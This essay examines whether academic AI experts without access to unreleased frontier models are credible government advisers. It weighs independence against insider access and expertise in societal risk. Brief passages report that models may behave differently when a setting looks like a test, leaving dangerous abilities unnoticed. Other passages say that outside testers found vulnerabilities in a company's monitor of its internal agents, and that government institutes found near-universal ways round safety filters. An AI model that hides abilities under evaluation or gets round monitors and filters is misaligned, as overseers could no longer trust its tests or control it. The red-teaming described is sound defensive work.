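# The credibility of academic AI experts without access to frontier models

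## Outside scientists and the AI models they cannot examine

Governments that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get much of their scientific advice from people outside the companies building it. Some of these advisers are university professors, others test AI models for non-profit organisations or government institutes, and a few used to work at the companies. Officials value them partly because they have no model to sell. But most of them cannot examine the newest systems, which the companies run in-house before anyone else can try them and sometimes never release.

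Outside scientists can give conflicting advice. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, privately told members of the US Congress that they had "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place, NDTV Profit reported. Two weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, who shares the Turing Award with Hinton, had "zero concerns" about human extinction from AI. Neither now works for a company that trains the most capable models, and legislators have no obvious way to tell how much that matters.

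A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains such models. Insiders are current employees of a frontier company who can see its unreleased models or research. Outside experts have relevant scientific training but do not work for a frontier company.

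### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large program made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful content. They then pretrain the model. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights slightly towards the right answer. After billions or trillions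 of examples, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The company then trains the base model further. Staff may give it worked examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a question about etiquette, the score might come from people who pick the better of two replies. For mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer against a known result or run the code through tests. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this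 later training, which outside scientists cannot examine, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Developers alternate between training and testing until a version meets their specification, so a released model usually has several earlier versions that no outsider ever tried. Some tests measure ordinary skills, such as fixing a bug in a program, while others check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Results have become harder to interpret, even for the people who run the tests, because models more often behave differently when the setting looks like a test. A dangerous ability can then go unnoticed.

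Before release, engineers turn the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. A scientist studying ChatGPT is studying all of these together, and may be unable to tell whether a model or the surrounding software produced a particular refusal. The company also keeps changing the product after release in response to how people use it.

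The public gets the product and whatever documents the company decides to publish. The training data, the logs of the training run, the earlier versions and the full test results generally stay with the staff, although some developers are very open. Bengio and colleagues say that public knowledge of how companies build, safeguard, test and use most of the advanced models is limited. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, as they accept, but it still makes the models harder to study.

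### Open weights, API access and internal deployment

How much an outside expert can learn about a model depends first on how the company makes it available. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and modify. A scientist can run such a model on her own computers, change it, and repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same weights. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The best open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones, though Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at less than a year.

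API (application programming interface) access means using a model over the internet without holding a copy. When a customer types a complaint into a shop's website, the shop's software may send the text to an AI company's computers and display the reply. The shop never sees the weights. A researcher with API access is in the same position. She can send ten thousand questions and study the answers, but she cannot examine the network that produced them, and the company can change or withdraw it. There are levels of access between using an API and holding a copy, and the differences between them matter a good deal to what a researcher can find out.

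Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or instead of public release. A typical user is an engineer who asks an unreleased model to write code for the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company's staff used widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from the preview version. That may be right, but outsiders could not repeat the measurement while the model remained in-house.

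Even when a company sells a model to the public, its own staff may use a noticeably different version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's private code or launch new training runs.

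A public release produces evidence whether or not the company wants it to. Users complain, researchers run experiments, journalists write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of this, so information comes out only when the company releases it. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where the regulator receives detailed trial plans before testing begins. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to report on the risks of internal use, but the required reports are confidential summaries for the state, without the underlying test data, so outside scientists learn little from them.

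Outsiders know some things about models that are still in-house. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results for it, including a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the company chose what to publish and when, and outsiders could not check the results.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Researchers did much of the foundational work on AI in universities. Until 2014, academic groups produced more notable machine-learning models each year than industry did, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). In 2023, industry produced 51 and academia 15, and at the end of 2024 no university could build a frontier system comparable to industry's. A scientist who helped found the field can therefore lack access to its latest models.

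Three such founders appear in almost every public argument about AI risk. In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, jointly awarded them its 2018 Turing Award. The citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

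Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end. He helped develop backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and passes it back through the layers to adjust their weights. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field came to accept neural networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded him and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton was recognised for the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses methods from statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of its examples.

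Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. His contributions include word embeddings, which represent each word as a pattern of activity in a neural network so that a program can work with relations between meanings. He also founded and works at LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research. Of the three, he has the most formal role in advising governments because he chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers for the report.

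Yann LeCun read Hinton's papers as a student, decided he needed to meet him, and later worked in his laboratory. He developed convolutional neural networks, which look for the same visual feature at every position in an image. A longtime professor at New York University, he joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory and later became Meta's chief AI scientist. He left in November 2025 after disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg about where AI was heading, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). He is now executive chairman of the Paris company AMI Labs.

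### Professors, outsiders and the people in between

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all had company ties while holding university posts, so they were not simply the academic side of a dispute with industry. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, published in the month they received the Turing Award, lists Hinton as an engineering fellow at Google, LeCun as director of AI research at Facebook, and Bengio as an adviser to Microsoft. In terms of access to models, Hinton did not become an outsider until 2023, and LeCun not until late 2025.

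LeCun's present position is even odder, because he is an outside expert with a stake in the question. He counts as an outsider in the sense given above because AMI Labs is not trying to build a better version of today's frontier models. But the company raised $1.03 billion on the premise that the big companies' language models are the wrong starting point for human-level AI, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), and its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Two more professors, from New York University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, hold senior posts there. A university title on a witness list is therefore little guide to who pays the witness or what he has been able to see.

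Companies also attract many new AI PhDs. Stanford HAI reports that in 2011 these graduates were equally likely to go into academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent were taking jobs in the private sector.

"Outside expert" covers people in different situations. University scientists choose their own questions and can publish unwelcome findings, but they work mostly with released models and published papers. The *International AI Safety Report* is a fair example of that position at its best. Its independent writers had full control of the text and took comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. The February 2026 edition relies on evidence published before December 2025.

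Non-profit evaluators specialise in testing what models can do and how safely companies handle them, and companies sometimes give them deeper access. David Rein of METR, one of these non-profits, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also questioned Anthropic's staff and read internal material to review the company's risk report. Outsiders can therefore have some access, but these arrangements depend on the company's invitation and cover only the parts it agrees to show.

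Government institutes have public money and official standing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch dangerous requests. The institutes found ways round the filters, including some that worked for almost any request, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. A university group with ordinary API access would have been attacking the finished product and would have known less about its defences.

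Former employees have seen the inside of a company, some of them recently, but their knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave, and their reasons for leaving can affect how others judge what they say. Hinton and LeCun belong to both this group and the university scientists.

There are three views on how far governments should trust outside scientists. The first is that independence should matter most, because scientists with no financial stake in the answer have the least reason to distort it. The second is that access should matter most, because people who work with unreleased models know things that nobody outside can yet know. The third is that neither independence nor access is enough to judge what AI will do to a society without expertise in the risk itself.

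## The case for trusting scientists outside the companies

People who put independence first tend to start from the purpose of universities. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) accept that companies now lead AI research and advise universities against trying to catch up. They want academics to judge the companies' claims instead, as "ethical and epistemic counterweights to private interests". That depends on what they call academic authority, "the institutional capacity to render knowledge credible, contestable, and independent of concentrated power". On this view, a government should listen to a professor who has never used an unreleased model, because the people who have used it work for the company selling it.

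Supporters make four arguments, some much stronger than others: outside scientists do not profit from their conclusions, they can publish and criticise without an employer's permission, they understand general principles that outlast any particular product, and the public trusts them more than it trusts the companies.

### Merton's norm of disinterestedness

A company about to sell a model gains if officials believe the model is safe, while a computer science professor earns the same salary either way. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why this matters in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it. "Communism", in Merton's sense, means sharing findings rather than owning them. Organised scepticism means testing every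 belief, including respected ones. Disinterestedness means having no personal or institutional stake in the answer, or at least behaving as if one had none.

Merton thought scientists stayed honest because other scientists checked their work. He saw no satisfactory evidence that they were unusually honest people, and he assumed they had the usual mixture of motives. A chemist who announces a new reaction knows that rivals will try it in their own laboratories, so faking it is a poor way to get ahead. Merton called this scrutiny "rigorous policing, to a degree perhaps unparalleled in any other field of activity".

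This policing supports the outsiders' case only in part. It works on claims that other scientists can check, such as a measurement of how often a released model gives wrong medical advice, but nobody can rerun a forecast of human extinction. Merton also warned that scientists would have more incentive to evade the norms if, like doctors and lawyers, they mainly served laypeople, who are easier to fool than colleagues. That warning applies to a professor who testifies to legislators.

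Peer review can also fail in academic publishing itself. Chesterman and Loy describe a peer-reviewed 2024 materials science article that opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", an obvious leftover from a chatbot.

Under universalism, scientists should judge a claim by its evidence, so a sound experiment from OpenAI deserves as much credit as the same experiment from Montréal. That seems right when the company publishes enough for others to repeat the work. When it publishes only the result, readers have to decide whether to take its word, and they can reasonably ask what it stands to gain. Disinterestedness therefore matters most when the evidence is secret, but that is also when outsiders know least.

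### How companies influence what researchers study

A financial stake can distort research without anyone reporting a false result, because companies choose which questions to pay for. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, looked for signs of this in about 9,250 AI papers from four fields, including computer vision and language processing, all with publicly available code. Roughly 80 per cent had only academic or other public-sector authors, 15 per cent had both public-sector and company authors, and 5 per cent had only company authors.

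Houssard measured the range of topics in each group's papers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share of the papers. Entropy is zero if every paper is on the same topic and rises as the papers spread more evenly over more topics. The academic group was by far the largest, so Houssard repeatedly drew samples of equal size and averaged the results. Academic papers covered a wider range of topics in all four fields. Papers with at least one industry author also had more familiar combinations of topics, and papers by mixed teams resembled those by purely industrial teams.

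This is only a correlation. A company may seek out academics who already work on the topics it likes, in which case the collaboration did not change their research. But the pattern also appears in earlier work Houssard cites by Klinger and colleagues and by Frank and colleagues, who found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when industry took part.

Safety research has a similar skew, according to Chesterman and Loy, who cite 2025 work by Strauss and colleagues. Company researchers concentrate on what happens before release, such as testing a model and training it to behave as its developers intend. They give less attention to problems that appear in use, such as a recruitment tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Chesterman and Loy blame the profit motive. A more mundane explanation is that only company staff can work on a model before its release,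 so they naturally do that part. People who worry about AI escaping human control may think the companies have picked the right topics. Still, a government that took advice only from company scientists would probably hear too little about the harms that appear once a model is in use.

Outside researchers take up some of the neglected questions. Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers, builds software for African languages, though there is often little commercial reason to do so. Chesterman and Loy admire it but admit that such groups are exceptions.

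### Freedom to publish and criticise

A university scientist can usually publish an awkward result without asking anyone. Merton regarded secrecy as the opposite of proper scientific conduct, since other scientists can neither use nor correct a finding they never see. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point in a May 2024 argument with Elon Musk on X, which Houssard quotes. He wrote that research has to be "correct and reproducible" to qualify as science, and that this requires a sufficiently detailed publication. By that standard, much of what frontier companies know about their unreleased models is not yet science, though it may be true.

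Houssard found that 23.2 per cent of purely academic papers went from an online draft to full publication, against 14.3 per cent of mixed papers and 4.7 per cent of industrial ones. These figures give this argument little support, because every paper in the sample was already online with its code, so they do not measure secrecy. The gap may exist because academics need formal publications to get jobs and promotions, while company scientists mostly do not. Houssard also found more predatory journals, which take authors' fees and do little checking, among the academic papers. A count of the papers that companies decided not to release would be far better evidence, but outsiders cannot compile one.

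Academics' freedom to criticise AI companies is probably worth more. A professor can say in public that OpenAI's safety tests are inadequate and keep her job, while an OpenAI employee who said so would be taking a risk. But academics' freedom has limits. Chesterman and Loy point out that researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial AI systems, which companies can restrict or withdraw at any time. They add that recent events in the United States have shown how a government can use research funding to force universities to comply. American professors who advise officials may now be less free to criticise them than to criticise OpenAI.

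### General principles and particular products

Companies release new models every few months, but the principles behind them change slowly. Developers still rely on backpropagation, which dates from the 1980s. A scientist who understands training can therefore predict some faults without access to the model. For example, if a company trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the training is likely to make those answers flattering, because people often give high scores to answers that agree with them.

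Outsiders do need access, or someone else's measurements, to say how bad the flattery is or whether the company has already fixed it. General principles are a good guide to what can go wrong but a poor guide to how serious the problem is in a given model. They also leave a great deal open, and Hinton and LeCun, who understand them about as well as anyone, disagree completely about the risk of human extinction from AI. Universities may not have learned some of the newer principles, because these come from later stages of training that outsiders cannot examine.

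Universities are also no longer the only places doing deep science. Chesterman and Loy describe the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a disquieting moment for academics. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting the structure of proteins, research that a company had conceived, carried out and paid for. Chesterman and Loy also worry that young researchers will learn to write instructions for commercial models without mastering the underlying methods. If they are right, the argument from general principles applies better to Hinton's generation than to the next one.

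### Whom the public trusts on AI

People are more likely to accept a decision if they trust the advice behind it, and more people trust independent experts than AI companies. In the largest recent survey, Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier company, had YouGov question 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic says respondents were asked whom they trust to make decisions on how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first with 43 per cent, followed by the federal government and international bodies with 20 per cent each, state and local government with 19 per cent, and AI companies with 15 per cent. The result for AI companies is easier to believe because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want it.

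However, the phrase "independent experts" is vague. Respondents may have had in mind a university professor, a non-profit tester or nobody in particular. The word "independent" also tends to encourage a favourable answer, yet fewer than half of respondents gave one.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) reports public trust in scientists in general. Interviewers asked a nationally representative panel of American adults how much they trusted various groups to "act in the best interest of people like you". In February 2025, 70 per cent of 1,716 respondents trusted scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 30 per cent for business leaders. A year later, the figure for scientists was still 70 per cent, among 1,650 respondents.

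Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general in Annenberg surveys from 2023 to 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was a fear of unintended consequences. Some respondents probably pictured company staff when they heard "AI scientists", so it is hard to say how far the suspicion extends to professors.

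People don't especially trust universities on AI either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scores institutions by the share of people who say they can trust them to use AI responsibly, minus the share who say they cannot. Schools and universities scored −3, AI companies −14 and large technology companies −18. These scores measure trust in how institutions use AI, which is different from trust in their advice about it.

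People who distrust AI companies may still support a role for them in funding research and regulating AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that the designers of generative AI, which produces text or images, had the public's best interest in mind. Yet 52 per cent supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46.5 per cent for federal funding. Across 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found that 65 per cent supported regulation by the industry itself and 64 per cent supported a dedicated independent regulator.

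Public trust in an adviser helps a government that needs people to accept its decision, but it would help just as much if the adviser were wrong. Trust also does not mean that people think scientists are disinterested. In February 2026, Annenberg interviewers asked 832 members of their panel whether scientists will cut corners if that is what it takes to win grants and get published. 39 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed.

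### The interests of outside scientists

Those 39 per cent have a point, and it is the main objection to trusting outsiders for their independence. A professor needs grants, which may come from a company, a ministry or a foundation that worries about AI risk. A scientist who has spent years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, would be embarrassed to change his mind. LeCun's investors are betting that he is right about language models, and Bengio's LawZero would find it harder to raise money if everyone decided that AI was safe. Chesterman and Loy, who want universities to act as counterweights, are themselves senior administrators at the National University of Singapore.

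The usual reply is that these interests are smaller than a company's and conflict with one another. A tenured professor who is wrong about AI keeps her salary, while an employee with shares could lose a fortune if a regulator blocks a product. LawZero and LeCun's company benefit from different conclusions, so an official who hears from both can compare their claims. This argument works reasonably well for a large panel whose members have different backers. It fails for a single witness, whose bias nobody offsets, and for founders, whose stake can be larger than any employee's. It also fails when the outsiders share a bias, which inviting more professors would not correct. They may share one because they depend on the same few companies for computing power, or because they all get more money and attention when AI seems momentous.

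## The case that current knowledge lies inside the companies

An adviser's independence does not make up for evidence they have not seen. In the spring of 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. ChatGPT appeared that November. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company began offering Claude to customers only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. So for part of 2022, a professor could have given officials an honest but wrong account of what chatbots could do.

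### What company staff can see

People who put access first only have to show that company staff have better evidence than professors, not that they are cleverer or more honest. Staff can use a model months before the public can, and some use versions that the public never gets.

Engineers at frontier companies also know what has failed. If a university group publishes a training method that improves a small model, these engineers may have found a year earlier that it made no difference to a large one. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, so a professor who follows the literature closely may expect too much from the method. Companies do not publish all their successes either. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

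Staff may also notice sooner how fast models are improving. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic measured how language models got better as they grew larger and trained on more data. The improvement followed a regular pattern, known as a scaling law, so the team could estimate how much better a much larger model would be before training it. They went on to lead the work on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Outsiders could read about scaling laws once the team published them, but few universities could have afforded to train GPT-3 to see whether the pattern held.

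Some of what staff know is hard to write down. An engineer who has watched dozens of training runs may recognise trouble early in the next one without being able to say exactly how. Papers leave this out even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Inside knowledge is patchy, though. An OpenAI engineer is an outsider at Anthropic, and someone who works on ChatGPT's payment system may know less about the next model than a well-connected professor does.

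### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself.

Harry Collins's own experience shows that even a very well-informed outsider can depend on an insider. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins said Barish did not yet understand the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish replied that the prototype was already almost sensitive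 enough and that the rest was engineering. Collins could argue about this at a technical level although he was not a physicist, but he had taken his side of the argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist. LIGO went ahead, and in 2015 an upgraded version of the large detectors recorded gravitational waves.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that someone immersed in a field's conversation can understand the field as well as its practitioners do, at least for making technical judgements. To test the limits of this idea, they ran imitation games with blind people, in which participants try to talk as members of another group would. They expected to find a point at which blind people could no longer talk as sighted people do, but to their surprise found none. They admit that their claim is hard to prove or disprove.

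If they are right, a professor does not need a job at OpenAI to judge its work. Science already relies on people in roughly that position. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) points out that peer reviewers and committee members mostly act as interactional experts, yet clearly contribute to technical decisions.

Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise withers or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say this needs testing. Gravitational-wave physicists let Collins sit among them for years, but company staff cannot talk as freely about an unreleased model. A professor who was fluent in the field in 2022 may therefore now know only that year's methods.

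Reading a field's literature is a poor substitute for talking with the people who work in it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on Collins and Evans's 2007 book, describes a lower level of expertise called primary source knowledge, which people get from that literature. According to the notes, such readers may not know what matters to the field. A professor who has read every document a company has published about its models could be in this position and feel no less sure of himself. Collins and Evans argue in their 2002 paper that scientists outside a specialism often become certain before the specialists do, because the summaries they read leave out the doubts. Officials who take confidence as a sign of knowledge could therefore pick the wrong witness.

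But people without impressive jobs can have practical expertise too. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists paid little attention to the farmers, who knew far more about how sheep grazed there. Collins and colleagues count those farmers as technical experts. By the same reasoning, a company engineer without a doctorate could count as an expert, because the engineer may understand a training run better than a famous professor. So could a nurse who uses a chatbot on a hospital ward, because she may know about failures that nobody at the company has noticed.

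Collins and colleagues also separate the technical side of a public decision from the political side. People earn a say in the technical side through expertise and in the political side by having a stake in the result. In a democracy, the political side should take priority. An engineer who knows what a model can do should therefore be heard on that, but has no special right to decide whether the public should accept the risk. The engineer's claim to be heard also doesn't pass to a company representative who knows less. A chief executive or lobbyist who testifies for the company may have only interactional expertise, meaning that they can discuss the technical work but can't do it.

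Some philosophers think the category is too loose. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators alike. The worry is fair in AI, where many people can sound fluent after a few months of listening to podcasts. The distinction is still useful because it gives officials a reason to ask outside experts which company researchers they talk to and when they last did.

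### Anthropic's argument for building frontier models

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research itself requires frontier models. It reasoned that science moves faster when researchers can test their ideas on the thing they are studying, and that people who work only from theory may worry about problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Anthropic accepted that researchers could run such experiments on small models, but it thought large models were qualitatively different from small ones, with changes that can be sudden and hard to predict.

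Anthropic gave several specific reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. For instance, researchers cannot learn to catch a strong model's deception by studying a model too weak to deceive anyone well. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work at all. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow, because they will have to rely on those methods in future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to come only from large models.

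The point about methods has weakened since 2023, because anyone can now download open-weight models far more capable than the ones Anthropic was using then. The point about evidence has held up better. Few officials would have believed Anthropic if it had used experiments on a small model to predict the jump in Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Anthropic also used the argument to explain why it exists, reasoning that if safety research needs frontier models, some institution has to work with large models and put safety first. But scientists can study a model they did not build. A government could require companies to give outside scientists access, and Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company has given selected outside researchers access since 2022. Anthropic replied in 2023 that research is not enough, because an organisation also has to know how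 to put safety findings into real products quickly. Even if that is true, it is a reason to have careful companies and does little to show whose advice governments should trust.

Building frontier models for the sake of safety can also bring the danger sooner. Anthropic acknowledged this and called it a difficult trade-off. But every company can reason the same way. Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, wrote that some developers have "talked themselves into continuing to work" on AI because they think that if they stopped, only less conscientious rivals would be building it. He called this reasoning a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk".

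### Interviews with company and university researchers

If inside knowledge matters, people at the companies should see some questions differently from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines one such question: whether AI will take over AI research. Some people expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds successively better AI until the process no longer needs humans.

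Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics: three professors, one postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits.

The groups agreed on much. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same route to it, in which models become very good at programming, then take on parts of research projects, and eventually run whole projects themselves.

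The interviewees disagreed about how hard this would be. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even human experts struggle to tell in advance which ideas will do so. But one of the three professors saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth overall, but sixteen interviews included technical doubts about it, and at least seven of those were with non-academics, since there were only nine academics.

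Company researchers attributed the divide to their own experience. One former employee said people inside the companies had watched models improve for years while one objection after another turned out to be wrong, though this account doesn't settle whether the sceptics' forecasts did so badly. Current employees said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One found academics "less clued in" than many politicians, and another said academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

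Academics described a culture made sceptical by decades of broken promises about AI, where reviewers reward criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

Officials can infer less from academics' scepticism than it seems if academics keep quiet about an idea to avoid ridicule, or if, as another PhD student thought, most AI researchers have never considered the problem. But none of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues quote points to an unreleased result that would settle the question. Confidentiality may have prevented them, but the interviews still show only what insiders believe, not the evidence that persuaded them. Participants also said that their colleagues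 tended to think as they did, so some of the agreement inside companies could come from people talking to one another.

Participants in the study also disagreed about whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Outsiders will fall further behind if companies don't. Those who expected companies to keep the models in-house said a company would not want to help its competitors, or would get more value from its limited computing power by using it for research. Others thought companies would have to sell access to satisfy their investors.

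The paper gives two different counts of these answers. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep advanced systems increasingly for internal use. In the main text, the figure is half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, or ten people. Six others gave mixed answers, but counting all of them would bring the total only to 16. The abstract's figure may cover something slightly different, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The safer reading is that internal use was the most common expectation and that the size of the majority is unclear.

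The study has other weaknesses. Field and colleagues found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already take self-improving AI seriously were probably more likely to hear about the study and agree to take part. The first author alone devised the categories for the answers, so it is unknown whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. For the charts comparing the groups, the team had Claude classify each participant's position from the transcript.

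The study also provides very little evidence about senior academics, whom governments usually consult, because its sample included only three professors. It is better evidence of why the two groups think differently than of how many people in each group hold a given view.

### Reasons to doubt the insiders

Company staff may have believed in rapid progress before they saw any secret model. Participants from the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join companies. If so, a survey would find more believers at Anthropic than at a university even if neither group had private evidence. A better test would be to question the same researchers before they joined a company and again a year later. The four former employees in the study held mixed views about how clear the path was.

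Critics also argue that companies gain from sounding powerful. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) concludes that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". A columnist in Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* wrote that the leading companies had been "advertising" since April that their research models were too dangerous to release. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics suspected a ploy to keep out smaller competitors, according to The Korea Times' *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead* (2026). Journalists may help companies sound powerful. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that the news treats people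 in the industry with credulity and puts their critics in a "sceptics box".

This suspicion is reasonable, but it can be used to dismiss anything a company says about its model, since a claim that the model is safe can be read as a sales pitch and a claim that it is dangerous as an attempt to look powerful. Warnings can also cost a company money by inviting regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list even remote risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to attract buyers.

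A company's claims about its internal models deserve more suspicion than its claims about released ones, even though its staff know most about the internal models. If the company overstates how well a released model writes code, customers will soon find out, but nobody outside can check its claims about a model it never releases.

In September 2026 a Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week, raised a different objection, that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". It was responding to warnings from two researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Post has its own conflict of interest, since its owner, Jeff Bezos,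 co-founded an AI company in 2025 and the editorial expressed concern that such warnings would lead Congress to overregulate.

The objection does not fully hold for the near future. The companies already have some models they have not released, and staff who have used them know things about them that outsiders do not. These staff can probably also predict the next models better, because they know what their company is training and what it has abandoned. This advantage shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and Anthropic's staff have no experience with the models that will exist in 2036. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that even the behaviour of near-future systems was very difficult to predict.

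A forecast of extinction also depends on more than a model's abilities. The Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that such predictions are better understood as "prophecies". He added that they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. The Post's editorial argued that AI developers cannot say how society will adapt. That is probably true of most professors of computer science as well.

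## The case that fame in neural networks is not expertise in societal risk

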